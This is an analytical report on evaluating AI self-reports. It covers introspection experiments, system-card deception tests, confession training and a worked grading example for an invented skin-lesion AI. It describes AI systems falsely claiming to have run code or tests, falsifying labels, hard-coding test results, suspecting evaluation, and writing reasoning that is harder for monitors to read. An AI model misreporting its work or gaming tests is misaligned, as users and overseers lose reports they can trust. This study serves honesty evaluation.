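In these studies, researchers work out what happened inside the network and compare it with the model's account. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reversed the order by putting a known concept into the network and asking the model whether it noticed. He proposed four criteria that a report must meet to count as introspective:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
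- **Grounding:** the report depends on the state it describes, and would change if that state changed. A model that calls itself a neural network because training taught it to say so is accurate, but its report is not grounded.
- **Internality:** the state influences the report inside the network. A model that writes three sentences about the sea, and then concludes that it must be thinking about the sea, has only read its own output.
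- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before or while it says so. If an injection merely pushes a model towards the word "love", it might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having noticed anything.

The main experiment went like this:

1. Find the directions for 50 randomly chosen words by the subtraction method.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
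3. Add one of the directions to the model's activity, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply.
4. Have another model check that the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.
5. Repeat the question with no injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and a suitable injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Its reports of an injected thought were therefore strong evidence of an injection, but its denials were only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials include an injection and the model reports only a fifth of them, about 44% of its "no" answers are wrong. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied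 detecting any injected thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes", so Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. The explanation in the prompt did matter. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

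A second experiment resembles the Swedish study in which people defended a choice they had not made. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked if it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activity while it read the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it gave a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the forced reply did not have this effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activity, as the grounding criterion requires, but it made up the reason.

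Lindsey says his experiments offer only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. He also warns that a model's further descriptions, such as calling an injected thought "overly intense", may be made up even when the model names the concept correctly.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

According to Ferrara (2026) in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Singh and colleagues argue that models tested with concept injection may only be detecting anomalies, because they cannot reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input.

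Lindsey's own results give this objection some support. When he injected much stronger random patterns, which stand for no known concept, Opus 4.1 also reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named followed no discernible pattern. He also points out that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it. Once the model has noticed something odd, it therefore needs little further self-knowledge to name the right word.

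In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model to identify it. In their best set-up, they could read the right answer from a layer near the end of the network 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Random noise of the same strength hardly affected whether the model reported an injection. A plain anomaly detector could not tell programming from death, so the network held some information about the injected concept.

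Whether the model reported this information depended on the prompt. When the team asked whether anyone had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they asked after giving the model a document explaining how it might detect an injection, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. The team also looked at what the model would have answered if the network had stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply before the output.

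Some of the rise may reflect general uncertainty, because injections also raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The document also helped a larger Qwen model, but it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, 2026) made the task harder to pass with a simple "yes". They gave three open models a text with ten marked positions, injected a concept at one position or at none, and asked which it was. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the models could not pick up clues from their own writing. On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials, depending on the model, compared with 10% for guessing among the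 positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These figures overstate the models' general performance, because the team used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

They also found some of the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, that were responsible. In each model, a group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the team made the later heads attend to a different position, that position became the most common answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar two-stage process, in which early features respond to the injection and suppress later ones that would otherwise lead the model to answer "no".

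Zou and colleagues reply to the critics that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the change, the dependence is internal to the network, and the report is more than a direct translation of the change into words. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help much with grading a stated reason like "because its border is regular", since the grader needs to know what influenced the diagnosis, not just that something did.

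### Eight models that noticed nothing

In eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, Ferrara found no ability to detect changes to their own internal activity. Ferrara altered this activity in several ways, asked the models whether anything had changed, and compared their replies with those from unaltered runs. The score for distinguishing altered from unaltered runs was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

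A probe that read the internal activity of the two models tested detected the changes with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, so the information was there to report. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, though the alterations were new to it. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes/no answer, but its stated confidence in that answer varied and separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647.

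This result conflicts less with the positive ones than it seems to. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model also answered "no" almost every time until they changed the prompt. Zou and colleagues succeeded with small models, but they chose the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best, and listed the possible answers. Together, the studies suggest that open models often contain information about a change to their activity but report it only under favourable conditions. If a developer asks a model whether someone has tampered with it, a "no" is therefore weak evidence that nobody has.

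### Asking for a number changes the state

Injections give researchers a known right answer, which is hard to get in ordinary use, but they are artificial, since no user adds a bread direction to a model's network. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tried to do without them by following eight open models through ordinary conversations, with 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9, in a side branch that did not affect the conversation. They compared these ratings with probe readings for the same four states.

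The ratings were only weakly related to the probes' readings from before the question. They were more closely related to readings taken just after it, because the question had changed the model's internal activity. The question moved the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the model's last reply. Asking a model how sure it is could also change the state the grader wants to measure, although Martorell and Bianchi did not test confidence.

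Even after the question, a rating often followed the wrong state. Across eight models and four states, only nine of the 32 ratings matched their own probe more closely than any of the other three. In one Llama model, the happiness rating was strongly associated with the probe for interest (0.77) but only weakly with the probe for happiness (0.10). Still, when the researchers pushed a model's activity along the direction for a state, the rating for that state moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 cases. By Lindsey's criteria, these ratings show some grounding but poor accuracy.

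A rating and a probe could also disagree because the probe measures the wrong thing. Martorell and Bianchi built the happiness probe by telling each model to act happy or sad and comparing its activity, so the probe might pick up a cheerful writing style. When they pushed activity along a probe's direction, the replies sounded more like the intended state, according to an AI judge, and telling a model to sound happier raised the happiness reading. These checks show that the probes track how a model expresses itself, but they can't rule out that a rating describes some other state that the probes miss. The finding that the question changes the readings holds even if the probes are misnamed.

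### Testing a self-description without reading it

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a sign that a self-report is true that would work even if nobody could understand the report. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for invented characters. For example, a character might choose between washing machines using hidden weights for five features, including noise and price. The researchers showed the model only which machine the character preferred, not the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked it how heavily it had weighed each feature.

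The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to describe itself.

Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early version and the other from the late one. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well and just one described its choices accurately.

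For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to making choices and to describing them. If the same components do both jobs, the two sets of contributions will be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The test doesn't involve comparing a model's descriptions with its choices, or even reading the descriptions.

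The difference between the groups is clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36, but the scores overlap. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate model would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues accept that their method separates groups better than individuals. They treat a high score as good evidence that a description is accurate, but a low score as little evidence that it is inaccurate. Every accurate model in this comparison started from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so the starting point may partly explain the difference in scores.

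A further test supports the idea of a shared cause. The researchers ranked the components by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The accurate models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components to recover the same amount.

This study partly answers the complaint about artificial injections, because the preferences came from training and the models used them to make choices. But five fixed weights are much simpler than whatever leads a system to call a lesion benign. To use the method on the skin-lesion system, researchers would compare the components that matter for the diagnosis with those that matter for the stated reason, "because its border is regular". They would first need to test similar systems whose reasons they already knew to be true or false, to learn what score a true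 reason usually gets.

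## False accounts of their own work by AI systems in use

A grader can check some self-reports without looking inside the network or editing the input. When an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) finishes a job, it usually reports what it did, for example "I ran the tests", "I read the file" or "I verified the source". The software around the model normally records its actions, so the grader can check the report against that record.

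### Checking a report against the log

To run a program, such as a set of tests, a language model writes a request. Another program carries out the request, records it in a log and returns the output to the model. The log is ground truth for claims about these actions, so a grader can mostly check "I ran the tests" by reading it, without choosing a stand-in for the model's internal state or running new trials.

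| Report | What the log should contain | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | A test command after the last change to the code, and its output | Whether the tests were any good |
| "I read the file" | A request that returned the whole file | Whether the model used what it read |
| "I verified the source" | A request that returned the source, with a passage that supports the claim | Whether the source is right |

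The order of the log entries matters. Suppose an agent reports that all 42 tests pass. In the log, the tests ran at 10:05 with 42 passes, and the agent changed the code at 10:12. The agent ran the tests before changing the code, so the version it handed over is untested.

A missing log entry proves a model's report of its work false only if the log covers everything the model could have done. The log also has to come from the surrounding software, because a model can write convincing fake test results in its reply. In the *Mata* case, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the court decisions it had invented was real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the decision was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, but it had no connection to either database.

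If the skin-lesion system wrote, "I compared this photograph with the two earlier ones", a grader could see in the log whether it had opened them, but not whether the comparison affected the diagnosis.

### A laptop that did not exist

The best-known investigation of AI systems' false claims about their own work is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce. Transluce tested a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had no tool for running code. When a user asked for a random prime number, the model gave a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model blamed a mistake in copying it from another window. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

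Transluce first noticed the behaviour in people's conversations with the model. It then had AI agents try to draw out similar claims in many more conversations, and searched the transcripts with an AI tool. False claims of having used a code tool were more common among OpenAI's reasoning models than among its ordinary chat models. Because the agents were trying to prompt such claims, the counts don't measure how often ordinary users would have encountered them.

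Transluce proposed several explanations without settling on one. Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage a model to bluff when it can't solve a problem. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it still has the tool when it doesn't. A third explanation is that OpenAI's software removed the model's written reasoning from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asked how it had found the prime, the model could no longer see what it had done and had to guess. This could explain the elaborate excuses, but not a false claim in the same reply as the answer, when the model could still see its reasoning.

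Users of the released o3 had similar complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who said the model tried to sneak invented information into his email drafts. Wildeford noticed because he read the drafts, but a collection of such reports leaves out users who didn't check. It also leaves out the total number of drafts, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

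### What OpenAI measured in 2026

o3 is now an old model, and OpenAI tests its newer ones for false reports before releasing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it began releasing in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's own tests. The last comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

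| Test | What counts against the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding deception | A final reply that misrepresents the work, such as a false claim of a completed action, access to a tool, a check or work still running in the background | GPT-5.6 Sol did this 4 times as often as Astra |
| Broken search tool | A final reply that doesn't admit that search was unavailable, on a task that would normally need it | GPT-5.6 Sol did this 10 times as often |
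| Simulated office use | Any misbehaviour of low or moderate severity, including deception and concealed uncertainty | Astra 13.62% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.46% |
| Data labelling (Apollo) | Deliberately false labels in a simulated research project | Astra 17 of 10,000 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 36 of 100 |

The first two results are for the models' maximum reasoning effort. A user can't work out from a ratio how often to expect a false report. "Four times as often" could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%. Even the underlying rates would not apply to ordinary work, because OpenAI picked coding tasks that tend to provoke dishonesty. It also left out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage deception, so the released products may do better than the models did in these tests.

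The broken-search test mostly detects omissions. A model that answers from memory without mentioning that the search failed may not have stated anything false, but it has misled the user about where its answer came from.

OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions of these tests on two more models. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work nearly 8 times as often as the newer GPT-6 Sol, and failed the search test nearly 16 times as often. These results don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra, because the ratios in the table come from the earlier versions. On a related test of whether models accept a blocked command, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% in the first version to 7.3% in the update.

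The simulation of office use is more informative because the total number of tasks is known. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models redo the final turn of each conversation, with another AI model simulating the software tools' responses. An automated monitor then looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Low-severity misbehaviour typically meant overstating confidence or claiming success too readily. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on more than one task in eight, though this figure also includes faults unrelated to honesty. Flags at severity 3 or above, for misbehaviour such as deleting a user's data without asking, were rare. Astra received 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

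The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because it is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to Astra writing less about its misbehaviour rather than misbehaving less. Comparing each final report with the log would avoid this problem, at least for claims about actions.

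Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had written this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This is some evidence that suspecting a test doesn't fully explain the difference, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

### What outsiders checked

Apollo's data-labelling test is the closest the card comes to an outside check on false reports. The models labelled data for a simulated study of AI model welfare and sometimes falsified the labels. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. The gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance, even though Apollo ran the older model only 100 times. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs with instructions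 stating that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but declined to treat them as substantial evidence about Astra. It had three days, and in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra did, the model wrote that it might be under evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute, the other outside group whose alignment tests the card reports, looked for attacks on outside software and sabotage of safety research. Neither group repeated OpenAI's tests of coding deception and broken search.

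Anthropic's claims about honesty also rest largely on its own tests. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports that the model was more honest than earlier ones when working as an agent, and less likely to keep quiet about flawed code. One test checks whether models describe code they have not properly read. It uses a function that limits a value, but neither the names in the code nor the documentation mentions the limit. A model that guesses from the names instead of tracing the value through the files will describe the function wrongly. Opus 4.8 was the first model to get a perfect score. This is good evidence about that particular shortcut, but the test can't measure any further improvement.

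Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. Franzen (2026) writes in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit used roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios and that the model beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure. The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so the overall result doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 falsely claims to have run a test. Anthropic says its alignment tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but still have limits. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition because an agent has the most to gain from a false report when it can't do the job.

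Outsiders tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but they checked less than a reader might easily assume. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access for ten working days and examined whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR states in its summary that it did not try to assess alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

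### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried to get accurate reports from a model after it has misbehaved. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at the company describe training a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its ordinary answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

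Under OpenAI's scheme, a judge scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. Suppose an agent cheats on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code, and gets a full point for it. If a confession could lose it that point, training would teach it to hide the cheating. Instead, it keeps the point and gets another for admitting what it did, so the scheme encourages honest confessions but does nothing to stop the cheating.

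A model will learn to make excuses if inventing a plausible one is easier than admitting a fault and the judge believes it. Joglekar and colleagues expect that the truth is usually easier to write. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. However, it often confessed even before the training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

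*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detailed figures for five tests of hallucination, which here means presenting invented information as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, but if the missing 4.7% were all hallucinations it didn't admit, the figure would still be about 84%.

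False confessions are the larger problem. The model confessed to a hallucination after about 21% of the answers that contained none. Such errors matter more in ordinary use, where hallucinations should be less common than in tests designed to produce them. If only 2% of answers contained a hallucination and the model confessed at the same rates, about one confession in 12 would be true. The rate of false confessions might be lower on easier questions, but anyone relying on the confessions would first need to measure it on those questions.

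Other developers are working on the same problem in different ways. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared ways to stop models from saying things they believe to be false. They had the most success with instructions that encourage honesty and with further training on general examples that discourage deception.

Neither approach helps with a fault the model fails to detect. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, a model won't confess to behaviour it doesn't identify as wrong. If an agent runs the tests in an old copy of the project, mistakes it for the current one and reports that everything passes, it won't confess, and a probe for deception might also find nothing. A grader who reads the log will see that the test command names the wrong folder.

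## A grading procedure, worked through on one case

Suppose an AI system at a clinic says, "I am 85% confident this skin lesion is benign, because its border is regular." To find any errors in this statement, a grader has to check six claims, and no single test covers them all. The system, the clinic and their results below are invented, but the results of named studies are real.

In the invented clinic, a surgeon removes the lesion and a pathologist finds it harmless. Two dermatologists who have not seen the system's reply look at the photograph and agree that the border is regular. The system's diagnosis is therefore correct, and so is the fact stated in its reason. The other four claims are harder to grade.

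### Confidence against results

The grader collects 200 lesions, each from a different patient, that the system called "benign" at 85% confidence and that surgeons later removed. Pathologists find that 150 of them, or 75%, were harmless. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the grader calculates a 95% confidence interval, using a formula whose intervals should contain the true rate in 95% of such studies:

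$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

The interval runs from about 69% to 81%. It excludes 85%, so the system is overconfident on lesions like these.

A smaller sample would probably have been enough. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases needed to tell a claimed rate $p_0$ from a different rate $p_1$. Here the rates are 85% and 75%:

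$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}}{0.85 - 0.75}\right)^2 \approx 113$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly failing a calibrated system to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a system that is right only 75% of the time. The test therefore needs about 110 cases, or about 10 more with a correction that NIST also gives. Distinguishing 85% from 80% would take about 430.

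Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Four photographs of each of 50 patients would carry less information than one photograph of each of 200 patients. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested language models playing games, reports that intervals were typically about four times as wide once the calculation accounted for the dependence between trials that shared a prompt and a game.

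The biopsies can also be wrong. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists reviewed 792 lesions and agreed unanimously on only 424. Suppose the pathologists' verdicts in the invented clinic were wrong at random in 14% of cases. A perfectly calibrated system would then appear to be right about 75% of the time (0.85 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.14), which is what the grader found.

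The grader therefore needs something better than one routine report per lesion. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* describes a careful procedure, in which the software stored its score before anyone had a biopsy result and the pathologists never saw the score. Two dermatologists independently classified each report with an unclear diagnosis, and a third settled any disagreement. This removes some errors but not all, because the dermatologists classified the reports without re-examining the tissue.

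Even with perfect biopsies, the verdict applies only to lesions that surgeons removed. Suppose the system stated 85% confidence that each of 1,000 lesions was harmless, and surgeons removed 200. If the other 800 were all harmless, the system was right 95% of the time and was underconfident overall. Biopsying every lesion would settle the matter, but according to *The Clinical Accuracy of Diagnosing Chronic Conjunctival Lesions*, a study of growths on the eye, that is neither practical nor ethical.

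### Confidence against the system's own state

The grader next shows the system the original photograph 20 more times, and the system answers "benign" 17 times, or 85% of the time. Its stated confidence therefore fits this measure of its state, although the system is miscalibrated.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because 20 samples are very few. The usual formula gives an interval of 69% to 101%, and no system can agree with itself more than 100% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the same fault in a real 20-question test of language models. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, as does *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) for yes/no results:

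$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of repeats that agree, $n$ is the number of repeats, and $z$ is 1.96. For 17 out of 20, the interval runs from 64% to 95%, so a stated confidence of 70% or 90% would also have been consistent with the repeats. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 200 repeats. For the 200 biopsies, the choice of formula hardly matters, since Wilson's gives 69% to 80%.

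This result also concerns a single photograph. To grade the whole system, the grader would repeat the procedure on many photographs and average the gaps, as the faithfulness formula does.

### The stated reason

To test the stated reason "because its border is regular", the grader edits photographs and checks whether the diagnosis changes. The grader uses three sets of 100 image pairs. Each pair has an original and an edited copy.

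| Edit | Pairs in which the diagnosis changed |
|---|---|
| Make a regular border ragged | 6 of 100 |
| Redraw a patch of skin far from the lesion | 5 of 100 |
| Remove a surgeon's ink mark | 40 of 100 |

Without the irrelevant edit in the middle row, the grader might conclude that the border decides six diagnoses in 100, when almost as many change after an edit that should not matter. Real models also change their answers after irrelevant edits. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes passing 500 pictures through an image editor told to change nothing. One model gave a different answer for 3.6% of them, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%, so the control has to give the model the same instructions as the test.

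With 100 pairs in each set, the one-point difference is compatible with a true effect of up to about eight points, so the grader can't claim that the border has no effect. The ink mark's effect is 35 points above the control, with an interval of about 24 to 45. The border may well be regular, but it isn't the main influence on the answers.

An ink effect of this size is realistic. Dermatologists often mark a lesion before a biopsy, so a system can learn to associate ink with cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a program approved for medical use in Europe on the same moles with and without ink. The program correctly cleared 90 of 107 harmless moles without ink, but only 49 of them with ink. When the researchers cropped the ink out, it cleared 104.

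That program was an older image classifier, but Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found the same shortcut in an open model that takes both pictures and text. When they drew blue and purple marks on pictures of skin, the model became more likely to answer "malignant". On darker skin this happened with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. A grader should therefore use the same prompt as the clinic, and photographs of the same range of patients that the clinic sees.

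The table describes how the system usually behaves, so the grader still has to test the answer this patient received. Suppose her photograph has no ink on it. The grader can make one copy in which the lesion's border is ragged and another in which the only change is an added ink mark, then run each copy 20 times. If the system still answers "benign" with the ragged border but not with the ink, its stated reason is probably false for her diagnosis too. However, colour or symmetry might have been enough to keep the answer at "benign", so the grader should also change those features together with the border.

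The explanations for the edited photographs are also worth reading. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) accept an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it, but they fail an explanation that still cites a removed feature. If the skin-lesion system writes "its border is regular" about a ragged border, it is either misreading the border or repeating a stock phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models Ding and colleagues tested, gave both an answer and an explanation consistent with the edited picture only 60% of the time. They take a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, and a pass to mean only that the test found no such evidence.

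### The basis

The patient's file holds three photographs, and the log shows the system opened only the latest. The earlier two would have shown whether the lesion was growing. The reply doesn't claim the system compared them, so it contains no false sentence about the examination. But a patient who knows all three are in her file will probably assume the system looked at them.

If the clinic's screen had shown the patient, next to the diagnosis, that the system reads one photograph at a time, the reply would not have misled her about this.

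### Separate verdicts

Each claim gets its own verdict. A claim is *wrong about the world* if it conflicts with an outside record, and *wrong about itself* if it conflicts with a test of the system's own state or processing. It is *misleading about its basis* if it implies that something was examined when it wasn't. It is *not determinable* if the evidence can't settle it. A claim that passes its test gets "no fault found" instead of "true", because a better test might still find a fault.

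| Claim | Invented evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion is benign | Biopsy: harmless | No fault found |
| The system is 85% sure | 17 of 20 repeats agree | No fault found, by this measure |
| Answers given at 85% are right about 85% of the time | 150 of 200 right | Wrong about the world, for lesions that surgeons removed |
| The border is regular | Two dermatologists agree | No fault found |
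| The regular border led to the answer | 6 changes in 100, against 5 for an irrelevant edit | Wrong about itself |
| A proper examination lies behind the answer | One photograph of three opened | Misleading about its basis |

The system passes on three claims out of six, so a single honesty score would be 50%. A second system could also score 50% if it called a melanoma benign, was just as overconfident, and misread a ragged border as regular. It would pass on the other three claims if it based its answer on that reading of the border, gave a confidence figure that matched its repeated answers, and opened every photograph. The second system needs to read images more accurately. The first got this diagnosis right, but its explanation would send a doctor to check the border when the problem is the ink.

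Missing evidence makes a single score more misleading. Suppose no biopsy results exist, so the grader leaves out the diagnosis and the calibration. The first system still scores 50%, with two passes out of four. The second scores 75%, because biopsy results would have exposed two of its three faults. A developer paid by the score would have a reason to collect fewer biopsies.

The way a score counts failures can also hide them. One score in *Counterfactual Tests* counts an explanation as a failure only if the edit changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention the edited object. Most edits didn't change the answer, so the eight models tested scored between 0.86 and 0.96. Under that rule, the skin-lesion system would get a perfect score on the border edits just by mentioning the border every time. A second score measures whether models mention an object more often when removing it shifts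 their answer probabilities more. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, the same models scored between 0.09 and 0.32.

### If no biopsy result ever arrives

Without biopsies, the verdicts on the diagnosis and on calibration become "not determinable". The other four don't change, so the grader can still report that the system gave a false reason and skipped two photographs.

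This situation is common. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* reports biopsy confirmation for 58% of its lesions, and for similar or lower shares of two other public collections. The treating specialist or a group of professionals labelled its other lesions. A study can accept such labels. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, for example, accepts follow-up or expert consensus instead of a biopsy for harmless-looking lesions. But the grader should then change the claim from "this lesion is benign" to one like "three dermatologists would also call this lesion benign", because a panel can settle only the second.

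A latent class model might estimate the error rates of the doctors on the panel from their disagreements, if their mistakes are independent. Follow-up helps more. If the lesion looks the same after a year, the diagnosis becomes more likely, and the grader can replace "not determinable" with a provisional verdict that gives the date and the reason.

### The legal counterparts

The verdicts correspond roughly to distinctions that courts already draw.

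| Verdict | Legal counterpart | Test for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the world | A false statement of fact, including one inside an opinion | Compare with the biopsy, the photograph or the record of past answers |
| Wrong about itself | An opinion the speaker does not hold, or a false account of why the speaker acted | Repeat the question; edit the input |
| Misleading about its basis | A sincere opinion that leaves out how little inquiry lay behind it | Read the log |
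| Not determinable | An accusation that the accuser fails to prove | Apply criteria published beforehand |

Miscalibration doesn't fit the first row well. Under *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion that turns out wrong is not a false statement of fact, and a single answer given at 85% can't show that the figure is unreliable. A better comparison is a developer who knows that these answers are right 75% of the time but lets the system keep displaying 85%, leaving out a known fact that undercuts the opinion.

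The last row has different consequences for a court and a grader. A court has to decide the case, so the defendant wins if the accuser fails to prove falsity. A grader can leave the question open, so nobody should advertise "not determinable" as a pass.

The comparison with *Edgington* fails on intent. The directors knew what they wanted the lender's money for, but the skin-lesion system may have no access to the process that produced its diagnosis, much like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings. "Wrong about itself" covers both a lie and an honest failure of self-knowledge. The tests above can't tell which occurred, so a finding of fraud would also need evidence of intent.

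The verdict on basis also depends on what a reasonable listener expects. Judges can draw on established customs in share offerings and medical consultations. There is no such custom yet for how many photographs an AI system should have examined before it says "benign", and a dermatologist reading the same reply might assume much less than the patient does. The grader has to fill this gap, for instance by asking a sample of patients, before anyone reads the log, what they think the system examined. Their answers may change as people get used to these systems, and the verdict would then change too.

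Finally, a court looking for a director's belief assumes that there is one, even if the evidence for it is indirect. A grader has only stand-ins for an AI system's belief, and these can disagree. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that even developers may have no direct access to an AI system's beliefs. The verdict should therefore always name the measure used, as the entry "no fault found, by this measure" does.

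### Safeguards

The people who judge the borders, the biopsies and the edited photographs should not know which system they are grading or what it answered. Someone who knows that a favourite product called the border regular may see a regular border. Blind checking also catches faulty edits, such as a ragged border that looks painted on, which would test how the system reacts to bad editing rather than to the border. In *Counterfactual Tests*, three annotators working blind judged 60 image pairs, and in 93% of their judgements the editor had removed the intended object.

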